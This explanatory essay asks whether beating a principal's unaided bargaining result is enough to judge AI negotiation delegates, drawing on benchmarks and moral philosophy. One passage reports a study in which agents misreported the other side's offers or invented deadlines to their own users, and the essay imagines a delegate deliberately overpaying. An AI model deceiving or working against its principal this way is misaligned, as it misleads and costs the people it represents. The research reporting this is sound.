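# The objection that a better-than-unaided-human standard excuses mediocre AI delegates

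## What the unaided-human floor asks of a delegate

An AI delegate is a software system that negotiates on a person's behalf and can commit that person to a deal. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a paper on training small language models to bargain, uses the word similarly, for a system that holds someone's preferences and is authorized to take actions with real consequences. The *principal* is the person the delegate acts for. The *counterparty* is the other side in the negotiation, which may be a person, a firm or another AI system.

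Such systems are already in use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that a tool named FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees for a week, with nobody approving deals along the way. The agents made 186 sales, worth a little over $4,000 in all (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026).

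One natural way to judge whether a delegate is good enough to handle a purchase is to compare it with the person it replaces. The *unaided result* is what the principal would have obtained by negotiating without the delegate. The *floor* is the requirement that the delegate's result be at least as good for the principal as the unaided result.

### One car, two delegates

Suppose a buyer would pay at most $10,000 for a used car, and the seller would accept no less than $8,000. These limits are their *reservation prices*, the worst prices at which each would still rather deal than walk away. A party's reservation price depends on what they would do if the talks failed. The buyer might buy a similar car across town, and the seller might accept a standing offer from a dealer.

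The *bargaining range* runs from $8,000 to $10,000. Both sides prefer any price inside it to no deal at all, so the haggling is only about who gets how much of the $2,000 in between. The *captured share* is the fraction that goes to the principal. For a buyer:

captured share = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

At a price of $10,000 the buyer captures nothing, and at $8,000 she captures everything. Researchers who test AI negotiators use the same quantity under other names. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a set of test negotiations, it goes by "outcome optimality" and runs from 0 to 1. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, call it the "pie share" and define it more generally. Each party's surplus is the value of the deal to that party minus the value of its best alternative, and its pie share is its own surplus divided by the sum of everyone's. With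 the car, the buyer's surplus is $10,000 minus the price and the seller's is the price minus $8,000. The two always add up to $2,000, so the price can only move money from one side to the other. (Once a warranty or a delivery date is also on the table the total can grow or shrink, and a delegate can then lose value by overlooking a swap that would have suited both sides. The car example leaves that complication out.)

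Left to herself, the buyer would pay $9,700. Delegate A would get her the car for $9,600, and delegate B for $9,000.

| | Price | Buyer's gain | Captured share | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | $9,700 | $300 | 15% | $1,700 |
| Delegate A | $9,600 | $400 | 20% | $1,600 |
| Delegate B | $9,000 | $1,000 | 50% | $1,000 |

For a buyer, a delegate meets the floor when its price is no higher than the unaided price. A and B both come in under $9,700, so both pass. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a price of exactly $9,700 would have passed too.

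The maker of A could accurately advertise it as "a third better than you would do alone", because $400 is a third more than $300. Yet the seller gets 80% of the bargaining range in the same deal. The slogan sounds impressive mainly because the buyer's unaided gain is so small. A saved her $100, about 1% of the price, and raised her share of the bargaining range by five percentage points. If she had been a worse haggler and would have paid $9,900 alone, the same purchase at $9,600 would have quadrupled her gain. A delegate looks better on this comparison the worse its principal is at bargaining, which is the basis for the charge that the floor excuses weak delegates.

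### Three other yardsticks

Whether A left money behind depends on how much one thinks it could have got. There are at least three ways to define that amount, and using the unaided-human floor is not one of them.

The most demanding standard is the best possible deal. For the buyer that is $8,000, and by that standard A left $1,600 unclaimed. This is too harsh for real negotiators, since the seller has no reason to reveal his limit, and a delegate that held out for $8,000 would often fail to buy the car. When limits are private, economists instead use an equilibrium, which is the course bargaining would take if each side made its best move given what it knows and revised its beliefs sensibly after every offer. Liang and Xu tested nine language models against this standard, in negotiations between a seller and a buyer who alone knows how strong demand for the goods will be. The models took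 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with the 1.25 predicted by the equilibrium. Before accounting for delay, their contracts realised 95.4% of the available joint gain; on the study's assumptions about impatience, delay then removed between 21% and 34% of that gain. An equilibrium is a precise standard, but computing it requires someone to specify the payoffs, the probabilities and the losses from waiting, none of which are given in an ordinary used-car sale.

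A second yardstick is the deal that a competent human negotiator would get. This can't be calculated from the two reservation prices, so one would have to send good hagglers to bargain with similar sellers and see what they paid. Zhu and colleagues used business-school students at the end of a negotiation course to stand in for competent humans, citing earlier research that found such students comparable to professionals. In a property sale where only the price was open, with students selling and OpenAI's GPT-5 buying, the model took 60.3% of the range on average and the students 39.7%. That is good evidence that GPT-5 can do at least as well as trained people when bargaining against them. The buyer needs a slightly different comparison, between the price the delegate gets and the price a trained human would get from the same seller.

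Another standard is the deal that the best available AI delegate would get. If B is the best on the market, A left $600 unclaimed by this measure. *Project Deal* reports a real case. Anthropic ran its office market four times, and in two of the runs it gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model at the time, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller and $65 with Opus, to the same buyer. But AI delegates did all the bargaining in all four runs, so nobody knows what the employees would have got by haggling for themselves. Haiku may have met the unaided-human floor for nearly all of them or for hardly any.

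This yardstick also shifts whenever a company releases a better model. A could meet it in March and fail it in April with no change in its code or in how it compares with the floor.

The choice of standard can reverse the verdict on a delegate in real studies as well as in made-up examples. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which groups of three trade coloured chips that each player values differently. Groups of unaided people realised 0.537 of the largest total gain that trading could have produced, while groups of AI agents realised 0.595 in simulation. The agents did about 11% better than the people but still missed some 40% of the maximum. These figures measure the group's total gain, not any one player's share. The maximum was calculated with access to everyone's private values, so part of the missing 40% is due to lack of information rather than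 poor play.

The pattern also holds outside bargaining. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People did better with the AI's help than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In a subset of 171 comparisons that also measured the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, calls beating the unaided person "human augmentation" and beating both the person and the machine "human-AI synergy". The effect sizes don't carry over to delegates, because a person shares the work in these experiments. But the results do show that, at least on average, it is ordinary to beat the unaided human and still miss a higher standard.

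### Why the floor is attractive

Of the four yardsticks, only the floor refers to what this particular buyer could have done for herself. Suppose another buyer has the same $10,000 limit but negotiates well and would talk the seller down to $9,000 on her own. If she uses A and pays $9,600, delegating has cost her $600. A fails the floor for her but passes it for the first buyer, even though the car, seller and price are the same, and a league table of models would not show that difference.

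Some evidence suggests that such differences between people survive delegation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experimental market, run by Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated for them. The results varied more than those of people bargaining face to face with people. If these differences do survive, the principal affects both prices being compared, the delegate's and the unaided one.

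The floor also matches a common understanding of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on the most widely accepted philosophical definition, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. If we assume that the principal would otherwise have bargained for herself, a delegate fails the floor exactly when it harms her. A delegate that pays $9,800 for the car fails. So does one that comes back with no car, because she would have been $300 ahead bargaining alone.

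The weakest group of models that Liang and Xu tested agreed to contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A principal who knew to refuse a losing deal would have done better without such a delegate, so the delegate falls below the unaided-human floor regardless of its record elsewhere.

Still, "does no harm" depends on the point of comparison, and someone has to choose that. Richens and colleagues note that the natural comparison for a drug is a placebo, while for a negligent medical decision it is standard clinical practice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) includes the choice in its definition, under which a person suffers harm only if her outcome also falls below some default level. If the default is what the buyer would have managed alone, A did her no harm, but if it is what a competent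 negotiator would have managed, A may have harmed her at the same $9,600.

The floor is easier to check than captured share in one way, because the buyer doesn't need to know the seller's limit. To know that A passed, she needs only the $9,600 A negotiated and the $9,700 she would have paid on her own, not the $8,000 the seller would have taken. Captured share does require the seller's limit, and Microsoft can calculate it exactly only because its researchers set both limits. But the floor is harder to check in another way, because the buyer never negotiated on her own and so can't look up the $9,700 any more than she can look up the seller's limit.

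Her own impressions may not help much. Employees in Anthropic's experiment rated the fairness of the deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The stronger model's deals averaged 4.05 and the weaker model's averaged 4.06. That compares one model with another, but it seems no easier for her to notice that a delegate did worse than she would have done alone.

So a tester will usually have to fall back on averages over many people, and even these can be hard to measure. In the chip game, Zhu and colleagues let human players hand their turns to the AI agent and compared them with unaided players from an earlier study. The individual gain was 0.028 on their scale, too small to distinguish from chance.

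A delegate could also beat its principals' unaided results on average while leaving many of them worse off. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but under the second treatment one patient in ten dies who would have lived without it. Read strictly, the floor applies to each principal and so forbids such a delegate, but it is less clear whether any test could enforce that reading.

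The floor as defined here concerns only results. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play seven bargaining games, including a used-car sale, in which the agent could consult a simulated user. In 14.3% of games the agents misbehaved toward their own user, for instance by misreporting the other side's offer or inventing a deadline, and this misbehavior was unrelated to the payouts. Delegate A might have done the same in reaching $9,600 and would still have met the floor.

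The buyer paid $100 less for her car than she would have alone, so she lost nothing by delegating. Does the fact that A met the standard show anything about how well A served her?

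## The objection, premise by premise

It shows only that she did no worse than she would have done alone. The objection to relying on the floor starts here. It has three premises:

1. A delegate can beat the unaided result and still get its principal much less than it could have got.
2. If a delegate falls short in a way that was avoidable, someone has that shortfall to answer for, even when the principal gains overall.
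3. If the floor is the *sole criterion*, a test that settles by itself whether a delegate is acceptable, then such a delegate passes and nobody has anything left to answer for.

It follows that the floor, used as the sole criterion, excuses shortfalls that it should not excuse.

The "someone" is normally the provider, the company that builds and runs the delegate, because software can't owe anyone an explanation or a refund. The argument is valid, but whether its premises are true depends heavily on what "could have got" and "passes" mean.

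### What A could have got

Add one detail to the car example, in which A paid $9,600. The provider had instructed A to accept the seller's first reasonable counteroffer. With instructions to haggle for one more round, A would have paid $9,300 on average to sellers like this one, at no extra cost to the provider and with no greater risk of losing the car. There are now three figures for what A left unclaimed:

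| What "could" refers to | Price | Value A left unclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's secret limit | $8,000 | $1,600 |
| Rival delegate B, at the same fee | $9,000 | $600 |
| A itself, with one more round of haggling | $9,300 | $300 |

The $1,600 is the largest figure but the least useful as a criticism. Suppose a delegate can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and as far as it knows, the seller's limit is equally likely to be $8,000, $8,800 or $9,500. An offer of $8,000 would gain the buyer $2,000 but succeed only one time in three, for an average gain of $667. An offer of $9,500 would always succeed and gain $500. An offer of $8,800 would gain $1,200 two times in three, for an average of $800, and no other offer does better. If the seller's limit turns out to be $8,000, the delegate has paid $800 more than necessary, even though it made the best offer it could with what it knew.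 So if "could" in the first premise refers to what was possible given the seller's secret limit, the premise is true of almost any delegate and is not a particular criticism of A.

The comparison with B gives the buyer a good reason to hire B, if B really charges the same fee, but it is a weaker complaint against A. If losing to a rival at the same fee were a fault, every provider except the best would be at fault, however carefully it worked, and no provider would be at fault if the whole industry were equally careless. I would be more comfortable treating B's result as evidence about whether A was at fault.

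The comparison with B shows that a buyer's delegate can get this car for $9,000 with current technology, so A's provider can't claim that the seller wouldn't have gone that low. It doesn't show whether the provider could have matched B without a better model or money it didn't have.

The $300 shortfall arose only because a line in A's instructions kept it from getting the lower price, and the provider could have changed that line. The figure is an average over similar sellers, so it doesn't rely on hindsight about this one. If the buyer herself had told A to close the deal by noon at whatever price the seller wanted, the shortfall would have been her choice, and A would have served her properly by following her instruction.

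This last sense of "could" makes the premise both true and damaging. A delegate can meet the better-than-unaided-human standard and still make a mistake that its provider could easily have fixed, and it is fair to hold such a mistake against the provider. Microsoft's benchmark draws a related distinction by scoring both the value a delegate secures and its "due diligence", the quality of its process measured against competent decision-making. A poor price suggests an avoidable shortfall if the process was sloppy, but may only mean the seller was stubborn if the process was diligent. How often real delegates fall short avoidably has to be measured.

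### Buyers who have not made up their minds

A defender of the floor can reply that measuring a shortfall requires preferences many people don't have. Suppose the deal also covers a warranty and a delivery date. The buyer can apply the floor with one comparison, between the deal A brought her and the one she would have made alone. To measure a shortfall, she has to rank A's deal against all the other packages A could have brought. Ten packages make 45 pairs, and to express the result as a share of the attainable value, she would also have to say how much better each package is than the next, when she may never have thought about what a warranty is worth to her.

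The difficulty may persist even after careful thought. Some philosophers, following Ruth Chang, hold that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz gives the example of Hong Kong's government, which has to weigh economic growth against benefits to migrants when it sets terms for temporary migrant workers. Muñoz thinks the government probably has little idea which terms would leave it no worse off than having no such programme. The car buyer has the same trouble with her warranty, on a smaller scale.

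But the first premise doesn't need a full ranking. A single comparison can also show that A fell short, as long as the other deal was attainable and is better than A's in some way and worse in none. If the same car was available with the same warranty on the same day for $300 less, a buyer who can't put a price on warranties can still see that the cheaper deal is better.

Vague preferences also make the floor hard to set. Say A pays $9,800 and gets a one-year warranty, while the buyer alone would have paid $9,700 and got none. If she finds the two deals on a par, A's deal is neither better than hers nor equal to it, so it isn't "at least as good" and A fails. Relaxing the floor to "not worse" would let A pass, but options on a par usually stay that way after a small change, so A could probably have paid another $50 and still passed.

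The reply does count against precise scores. With a real buyer, an evaluator would have to guess how much each term is worth to her, so a claim that her delegate got 62% of what was attainable could be much less exact than it sounds.

### One child or two

Even if A's shortfall was avoidable, the buyer is still $100 better off, and the provider never had to offer her a delegate. She may therefore seem to have no grounds for complaint.

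Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) poses a puzzle with the same structure and much higher stakes, which Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) discusses at length. Two children are in deadly danger. A bystander can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing his arms, or save both by sacrificing his arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. But if both judgments are right, it seems to follow that he ought to save neither child rather than save only one, which is very hard to believe.

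A's provider can offer no delegate, offer A as it stands, or offer A with the extra round of haggling. If it may offer nothing but is at fault for offering A as it stands, then it ought to withdraw A, and the buyer will pay $9,700. A defender of the floor can reply that if acting on the complaint would leave the buyer worse off, the complaint may be mistaken.

Horton's solution depends on what the bystander is willing to do. If he is willing to give up his arms to save one child, he can't cite the loss of his arms as a reason for not saving both. He ought to save both, and if he won't, he ought to save one. Pummer sees two difficulties with this view. First, nobody who makes a sacrifice ever goes beyond the call of duty, because being willing to make it creates the duty. Second, if two people both do nothing, the one who was willing to help acts wrongly while the one who was never willing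 does not, so selfish people would have weaker duties. Neither difficulty matters much for A. Selling a negotiation service is not a heroic sacrifice, and a provider that already runs A can't cite the expense of running it as a reason for leaving out a free round of haggling.

Pummer prefers to reject the step that leads to saving neither child. He imagines someone who can press one button to save a hundred children, or another to save the same hundred and also spare a different child the loss of a foot. Pressing either drops the person into a pit of red-hot coals. The person may press neither, and it seems wrong to press the first when the second requires no greater sacrifice. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that someone who won't press the second button must let a hundred children die. In Pummer's view, the bystander ought to save both children or neither, but if he isn't going to save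 both, he may save one. Likewise, the provider shouldn't leave out the free round of haggling, but if it is going to, it may still offer A. The buyer can then be glad of A and still have a complaint about the missing round.

Muñoz explains how both can be true by distinguishing moral reasons, which make an option better, from prerogatives, which justify an option without making it better. A person must do something only if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for every alternative. The bystander's prerogative to keep his arms justifies doing nothing, but it can't justify saving one child instead of two, because he loses his arms whether he saves one or both. Muñoz argues that a right not to make a sacrifice doesn't include a right to waste it. Similarly, the provider's freedom to stay out of the business doesn't entitle it to run the business carelessly.

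Some philosophers deny that saving one child is wrong. *Something Is Okay!* argues that people may do some of the good they could do for others without doing all of it. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects that arguments like Horton's and Pummer's treat doing the most good as the default and allow exceptions mainly because of what the agent would have to sacrifice. If these critics are right, the provider does not have to answer for A merely because a better A is possible.

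The objection could survive that, because the provider, unlike a bystander, took on a job for the buyer and spent her money. That relationship can create a duty of care, whatever one thinks a bystander owes strangers in a collapsing building. A $300 shortfall is also far less serious than a child's death. In a single sale it may be too small to call a wrong, and "something to answer for" may mean no more than a duty to explain and fix it. But a delegate repeats the same mistake in every negotiation, and over 100,000 similar purchases the missing round of haggling would cost buyers $30 million.

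### Good enough

The floor has the same form as *satisficing* consequentialism, a theory that moral philosophers have mostly treated harshly. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and traditionally they require the best available result. Satisficing consequentialists require only a result that is good enough. In the simplest version, any act whose result reaches a baseline is permissible.

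*Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley 2006) examines several versions of the view and argues that each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. The floor has this defect when it is the only standard. Suppose the seller offers the car at $9,000, but the delegate refuses and insists on paying $9,600. The delegate has deliberately wasted $600 of its principal's money, and it still clears the floor by $100.

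A failed to ask for a lower price, which is less perverse than refusing one. A defender of the floor could say that the test is meant for honest delegates of limited ability, and that another check should catch those that work against their principals. That is sensible, but the floor would then no longer be the sole criterion.

In the blog post *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts Bradley's criticism of baselines and proposes a different way to settle for less than the best: morality can demand only a limited amount of effort from a person, who must do as much good as possible within that limit. Bradley had already argued that adding the agent's personal sacrifice to the theory doesn't rescue it, so an effort limit is open to dispute as a theory of right and wrong. But it is an attractive way to judge a provider. A delegate that ends up at $9,600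 after making full use of a small computing budget would be acceptable, while one that ends up there because of a careless instruction would not.

In *Satisficing consequentialism*, Pettit and Slote (1984) make the related point that a policy of settling for less is irrational unless there is a good reason for it. Bargaining can provide plenty of good reasons, such as the risk that the seller walks away. In A's case the extra round was free and no riskier, so those reasons don't apply.

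### The buyer is better off

The provider might also argue that it had no duty to serve the buyer, that she chose its product freely, and that she came out ahead. Writers on exploitation call this defence the *non-worseness claim*. It holds that if someone has a right not to deal with another person at all, and the other person is better off with an unfair deal than with none, then making the unfair deal can't be seriously wrong. Alan Wertheimer named and stated the claim but, as Faraci (2019) points out in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, rejected it.

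Most of the debate is about sweatshops. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates, 2022) describes two American electronics firms. One uses sweatshops in China, and the other builds its products in automated factories in California. People condemn the first firm and praise the second, although the first does more for poor workers in China. Defenders of the non-worseness claim find that puzzling, because they don't see how it can be wrong for a firm to give those workers something they willingly accept if it may give them nothing.

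Faraci thinks the non-worseness claim gets its appeal from several confusions, including confusing how good an outcome is with whether someone acted rightly in bringing it about, and helping a person with sharing gains with her. It would be bizarre, he says, if giving a little to charity created a duty to give 10% of one's income. But an employer who pays too little, unlike a donor who gives little, is keeping an unfair portion of what he and the worker made together. Faraci doesn't claim to have disproved the non-worseness claim, and someone who thinks that only welfare and free choice matter can still accept it.

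Kates uses a cake to illustrate the point about sharing. If one person bakes it alone, he can give his neighbour as small a slice as he likes. If they bake it together, it belongs to both of them, and he has no right to decide her share by himself, even though he was free to bake with somebody else.

This argument doesn't directly apply to the car buyer. She didn't help to build A, and Kates says that consumers generally have no claim to the goods they want to buy, so she has no claim to better software on these grounds. The seller, not the provider, also got the $300 that the provider could have saved her. "Exploitation" seems the wrong word for a provider that was only careless, though it would fit better if sellers were paying the provider to close deals at high prices.

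Her complaint is simpler than the sweatshop worker's, because the $300 was hers to begin with. She needs only the principle that someone who spends another person's money on that person's behalf should take reasonable care with it, rather than a theory of how to divide a joint product. She did authorise A to pay up to $10,000, but A still had to avoid wasting her money.

It is harder to say whether the buyer agreed to the shortfall. Matt Zwolinski and Benjamin Powell, two defenders of sweatshops whom Kates discusses, argue that workers can waive whatever their employers owe them. Kates replies that waiving an obligation presupposes that it existed. Faraci adds that a creditor who accepts $50 because he has no way to collect the full $100 hasn't given up his right to the rest. The buyer has little to complain about if the provider told her that A settles quickly and skips the last round of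 haggling, and she chose A anyway. But if the provider told her only that A does "a third better than you would do alone", she had no way of knowing there was anything to waive.

Unlike the critics, Benjamin Ferguson, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, rejects the common view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair. He argues that many mutually beneficial but exploitative deals are not wrong when consent is valid. Even on his view, the provider would need the buyer's valid consent, which is doubtful if a slogan conceals the shortfall.

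### When doing better costs the provider more

All these arguments are easiest to accept when the improvement requires no extra sacrifice. The bystander loses his arms whether he saves one child or two. The sweatshop owners in Faraci's example, and in a similar one by Malmqvist and Szigeti (2019), could pay their workers more and still make a profit. *Effective altruism for everyone* (Horton and Pummer 2017) defends the principle that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for some good when the same sacrifice would achieve a greater one, but this principle doesn't cover improvements that require a greater sacrifice.

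Better haggling might well cost extra. Suppose that getting the car for $9,300 takes a stronger model, which costs the provider an additional $400 to run. The improvement then costs more than the $300 it saves the buyer, so nobody has reason to fix A's shortfall. If the stronger model costs only $2 more, the provider does have some prerogative, in Muñoz's terms, to save the $2, but saving $2 is a weak justification for losing the buyer $300.

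Suppose instead that the stronger model costs an additional $50. The provider could charge an extra $150 for it, which would earn the provider $100 more than before and still save the buyer $150 overall. Any surcharge between $50 and $300 would leave both better off. Since the provider can recover the added cost by charging more, that cost is a poor reason not to offer the better version.

Muñoz reports that Horton uses a similar idea in his later work on exploitation. An employer who could profit from a desperate worker could usually also offer an "even deal", on which the employer breaks even and the worker gets much better terms. Since that would help the worker at no net cost, Horton thinks the employer is wrong not to offer at least this much. Muñoz objects that an even deal isn't always possible, for legal or market reasons. A's provider could face the same problem if maintaining two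 versions costs more than the surcharge brings in, or if buyers don't believe the second version is better and won't pay for it. In that case A as it stands may be the best the provider can reasonably do, and the provider has done nothing wrong. But its excuse is then the cost of doing better, not the fact that A beat $9,700.

### What a pass may mean

The third premise is that once a delegate meets the floor, nobody has anything left to answer for. This is true only if a pass is meant as a *release from blame* for whatever the delegate failed to get. A pass could instead be meant only as *permission* to offer the delegate, so that no regulator or marketplace stops people from using it, or as a *certificate* that the delegate serves its principal well.

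The objection doesn't show that using A should be forbidden. Getting from "the provider has a shortfall to answer for" to "nobody should be allowed to use A" would require a step like the earlier one from "saving one child is wrong" to "save neither". Faraci defends a similar position about employers, which he calls the Reasonable View. On this view, an employer may act wrongly by paying an unfair wage, but outsiders should still leave the arrangement alone. The employer can pay a fair wage, while outsiders in his example can only allow the job or make it disappear, and the worker loses most if it disappears.

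A regulator that can only allow A or ban it is in the same position. If it bans A and the buyer haggles for herself, she pays $100 more. She might turn to B instead, but the regulator could achieve that by telling her about B. The argument changes if the regulator can require the extra round of haggling without driving A off the market. Faraci assumes that outsiders have no such option, though he acknowledges that some critics of sweatshops think they do. On Pummer's view, though, a provider that leaves out a free improvement acts wrongly even if others should let it carry on.

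A pass is almost no evidence that a delegate served the buyer well. A, B and the delegate that turned down $9,000 in order to pay more all pass, so the buyer can't tell from the result which of them served her well. A pass is also least informative for the weakest hagglers, who most need the information. If a buyer would have paid $9,900 on her own, a delegate passes by paying $9,850.

Passing the standard answers the charge that the provider's delegate left the buyer worse off than she would have been on her own, but not the charge that the provider carelessly lost her $300. *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, similarly argues that telling exploited people they benefited and consented is not enough to dismiss their claim for redress. The same reasoning can apply to the buyer even if she wasn't exploited.

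If the provider owes her anything, it can reasonably owe at most the $300. The $1,600 between A's price and the seller's limit was never realistically available, and the $600 between A and B may reflect a better model that the provider didn't have. Another provider might have taken every reasonable step and still paid $9,600, and it would owe her nothing, but the floor excuses both providers equally.

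## How much value AI delegates leave unclaimed

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench (2026) scores both the result and the process, giving a first measure of how often delegates fall short through carelessness.

### Two jobs and two scores

In the marketplace task, a delegate buys one product from a seller. Each side has a secret reservation price, and the seller's is always lower, so a deal is always possible. The seller's first price is always above the buyer's reservation price. Accepting it would be worse than walking away, so the delegate has to haggle to gain anything.

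In the calendar task, a delegate manages a user's calendar for one day while another person's agent requests a meeting. The delegate has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user values each time slot. The other agent's scores are the exact reverse, so the user's favourite slot has the other agent's lowest score. At least three slots are free on both calendars, and the first request always clashes with something the user has already planned.

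The counterparty in both tasks is always Google's Gemini 3 Flash at a medium reasoning setting, so differences in the scores come from the delegates. It makes the first proposal, and the talks last at most ten rounds. Microsoft tested four models as delegates: GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at high reasoning settings. Each model was tested with two prompts. The basic prompt described only the role and the tools, while the "defensive" prompt also told the delegate to consult every available source and press for the best possible outcome for the user.

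The first score is the captured share. In the calendar task, it measures where the chosen slot lies between the worst and best slots that both sides have free. If those slots are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the user, a meeting in the middle one scores 0.5.

The due diligence score is the fraction of the delegate's decisions that match those of a fixed "reasonable agent", so six matches in eight decisions would score 0.75. The reasonable agent is a simple procedure that collects the relevant information before acting, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only when it has run out of better options. This procedure reflects Microsoft's own idea of competence, and a delegate that found a cleverer strategy would score lower for departing from it.

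Splitting both scores at 0.5 gives four categories:

| | Captured share below 0.5 | Captured share 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence 0.5 or more | Ineffective | Robust |
| Due diligence below 0.5 | Negligent | Lucky |

### Diligent and still at the limit

The delegates nearly always booked the meeting or bought the product, so they would all have passed a test that only counted completed tasks. But in the marketplace, all four models paid prices at or near the buyer's limit, so their captured share was close to zero. In the car example, such a delegate would buy the car for about $10,000. The seller would get almost all of the $2,000, and the buyer would be hardly better off than if she hadn't bought the car.

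GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of marketplace tasks, meaning that it neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price. The other three models were ineffective in about 90%, meaning that they haggled sensibly but still paid close to the limit. If a provider is responsible only for avoidable shortfalls, GPT-4.1's record looks worse than the others', even though buyers would have paid about the same with any of the four.

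Still, calling a delegate "ineffective" does little to excuse it, because a delegate needs to match the reasonable agent in only half its decisions to count as diligent. It can therefore qualify even if it prepares properly and then gives way at the end. Microsoft describes a calendar task in which GPT-4.1 first proposed the user's favourite slot, then gave in early and accepted a poor one.

The delegates did better with calendars. Every model was robust in more than half of those tasks, from 63% for GPT-4.1 to 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. Microsoft also reports that calendar outcomes averaged below the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 90%. If Gemini got at least half of the available value in 90% of tasks, its average must be at least 0.45, and it could be below 0.5 only if most of those outcomes were barely above half. Perhaps the two results come from different prompts.

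The defensive prompt helped GPT-5.4 the most, raising its captured share by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace. It barely changed GPT-4.1's results. A score near zero would still be low after a gain of 0.12, but on the car's $2,000 range that gain would be worth $240, and the provider would only have to add a few sentences to the prompt. Leaving those sentences out is very similar to leaving the round of haggling out of delegate A's instructions.

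Agents failed more crudely in an earlier Microsoft simulation of a market with many agents. They accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time without exploring alternatives. The first proposal may be good, but an agent can't know that without looking at others.

### The same model near zero and at 80%

A captured share near zero may reflect the test as much as the models. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, which came out in August 2026, reports results on adapted versions of the same two tasks:

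| Delegate | Marketplace | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.804 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.727 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.702 |
| Small model, untrained | 0.174 | 0.301 |
| Small model, trained on the task | 0.838 | 0.540 |

GPT-4.1 gave away nearly everything in the original marketplace but took 80% of the range in this one. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the set-up. The later study used different software around the models and, at least in its final tests, three opponents instead of one, and either change could be responsible.

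A captured share depends on the counterparty as well as the delegate, so it is hard to read as a grade for the delegate alone. GPT-5.5's score of 0.985 would mean buying the car for $8,030 from a seller whose secret limit was $8,000, which a seller with any skill would not allow. A score of 1 isn't a sensible target, because if every buyer and seller used the same model, its average share in the deals it closed would be exactly 0.5, however good it was.

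Comparisons within one set-up are safer. The small model in the table is open and has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than its rivals. Its developers first trained it to imitate examples of good bargaining, then rewarded it for the share it captured over many practice deals. Its marketplace score rose from 0.174 to 0.838, so a provider willing to train the model could capture most of the value it had left unclaimed. Much of the change was in the opening offers. After training, 78% of the buyer's opening offers were below its target price, compared with 3% before.

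Training on one task sometimes made the model worse at others. Practice in the marketplace lowered its score in a job negotiation from 0.479 to 0.371, and practice with calendars nearly halved its score in haggling over Craigslist goods. A provider could therefore argue that fixing one shortfall creates another. That excuse has limits, because the researchers trained a single small model on six kinds of task, in a carefully chosen order, and it averaged 0.627 across them, about the same as GPT-4.1.

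### Rules without any intelligence

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replace the variable opponent with a program. In their test, TERMS-Bench, the program starts each negotiation with a secret limit, a degree of urgency and an aggressive, neutral or conciliatory stance. Fixed probabilities then govern whether it accepts, makes a counteroffer or leaves. A language model puts its moves into words but does not influence its prices. Thirteen models each went through the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of the negotiations no deal was possible, and the right move was to walk away.

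The researchers also entered three rules that involve no thinking. With each offer, a rule gives up a fixed fraction of the distance left to its limit. For example, a car buyer with a $10,000 limit who opens at $7,000 and concedes 10% of the remaining gap each time would next offer $7,300 and then $7,570, whatever the seller did.

| Negotiator | Deals closed when possible | Captured share |
|---|---|---|
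| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| Rule conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| Rule conceding 10% | 94.5% | 0.290 |
| Rule conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |

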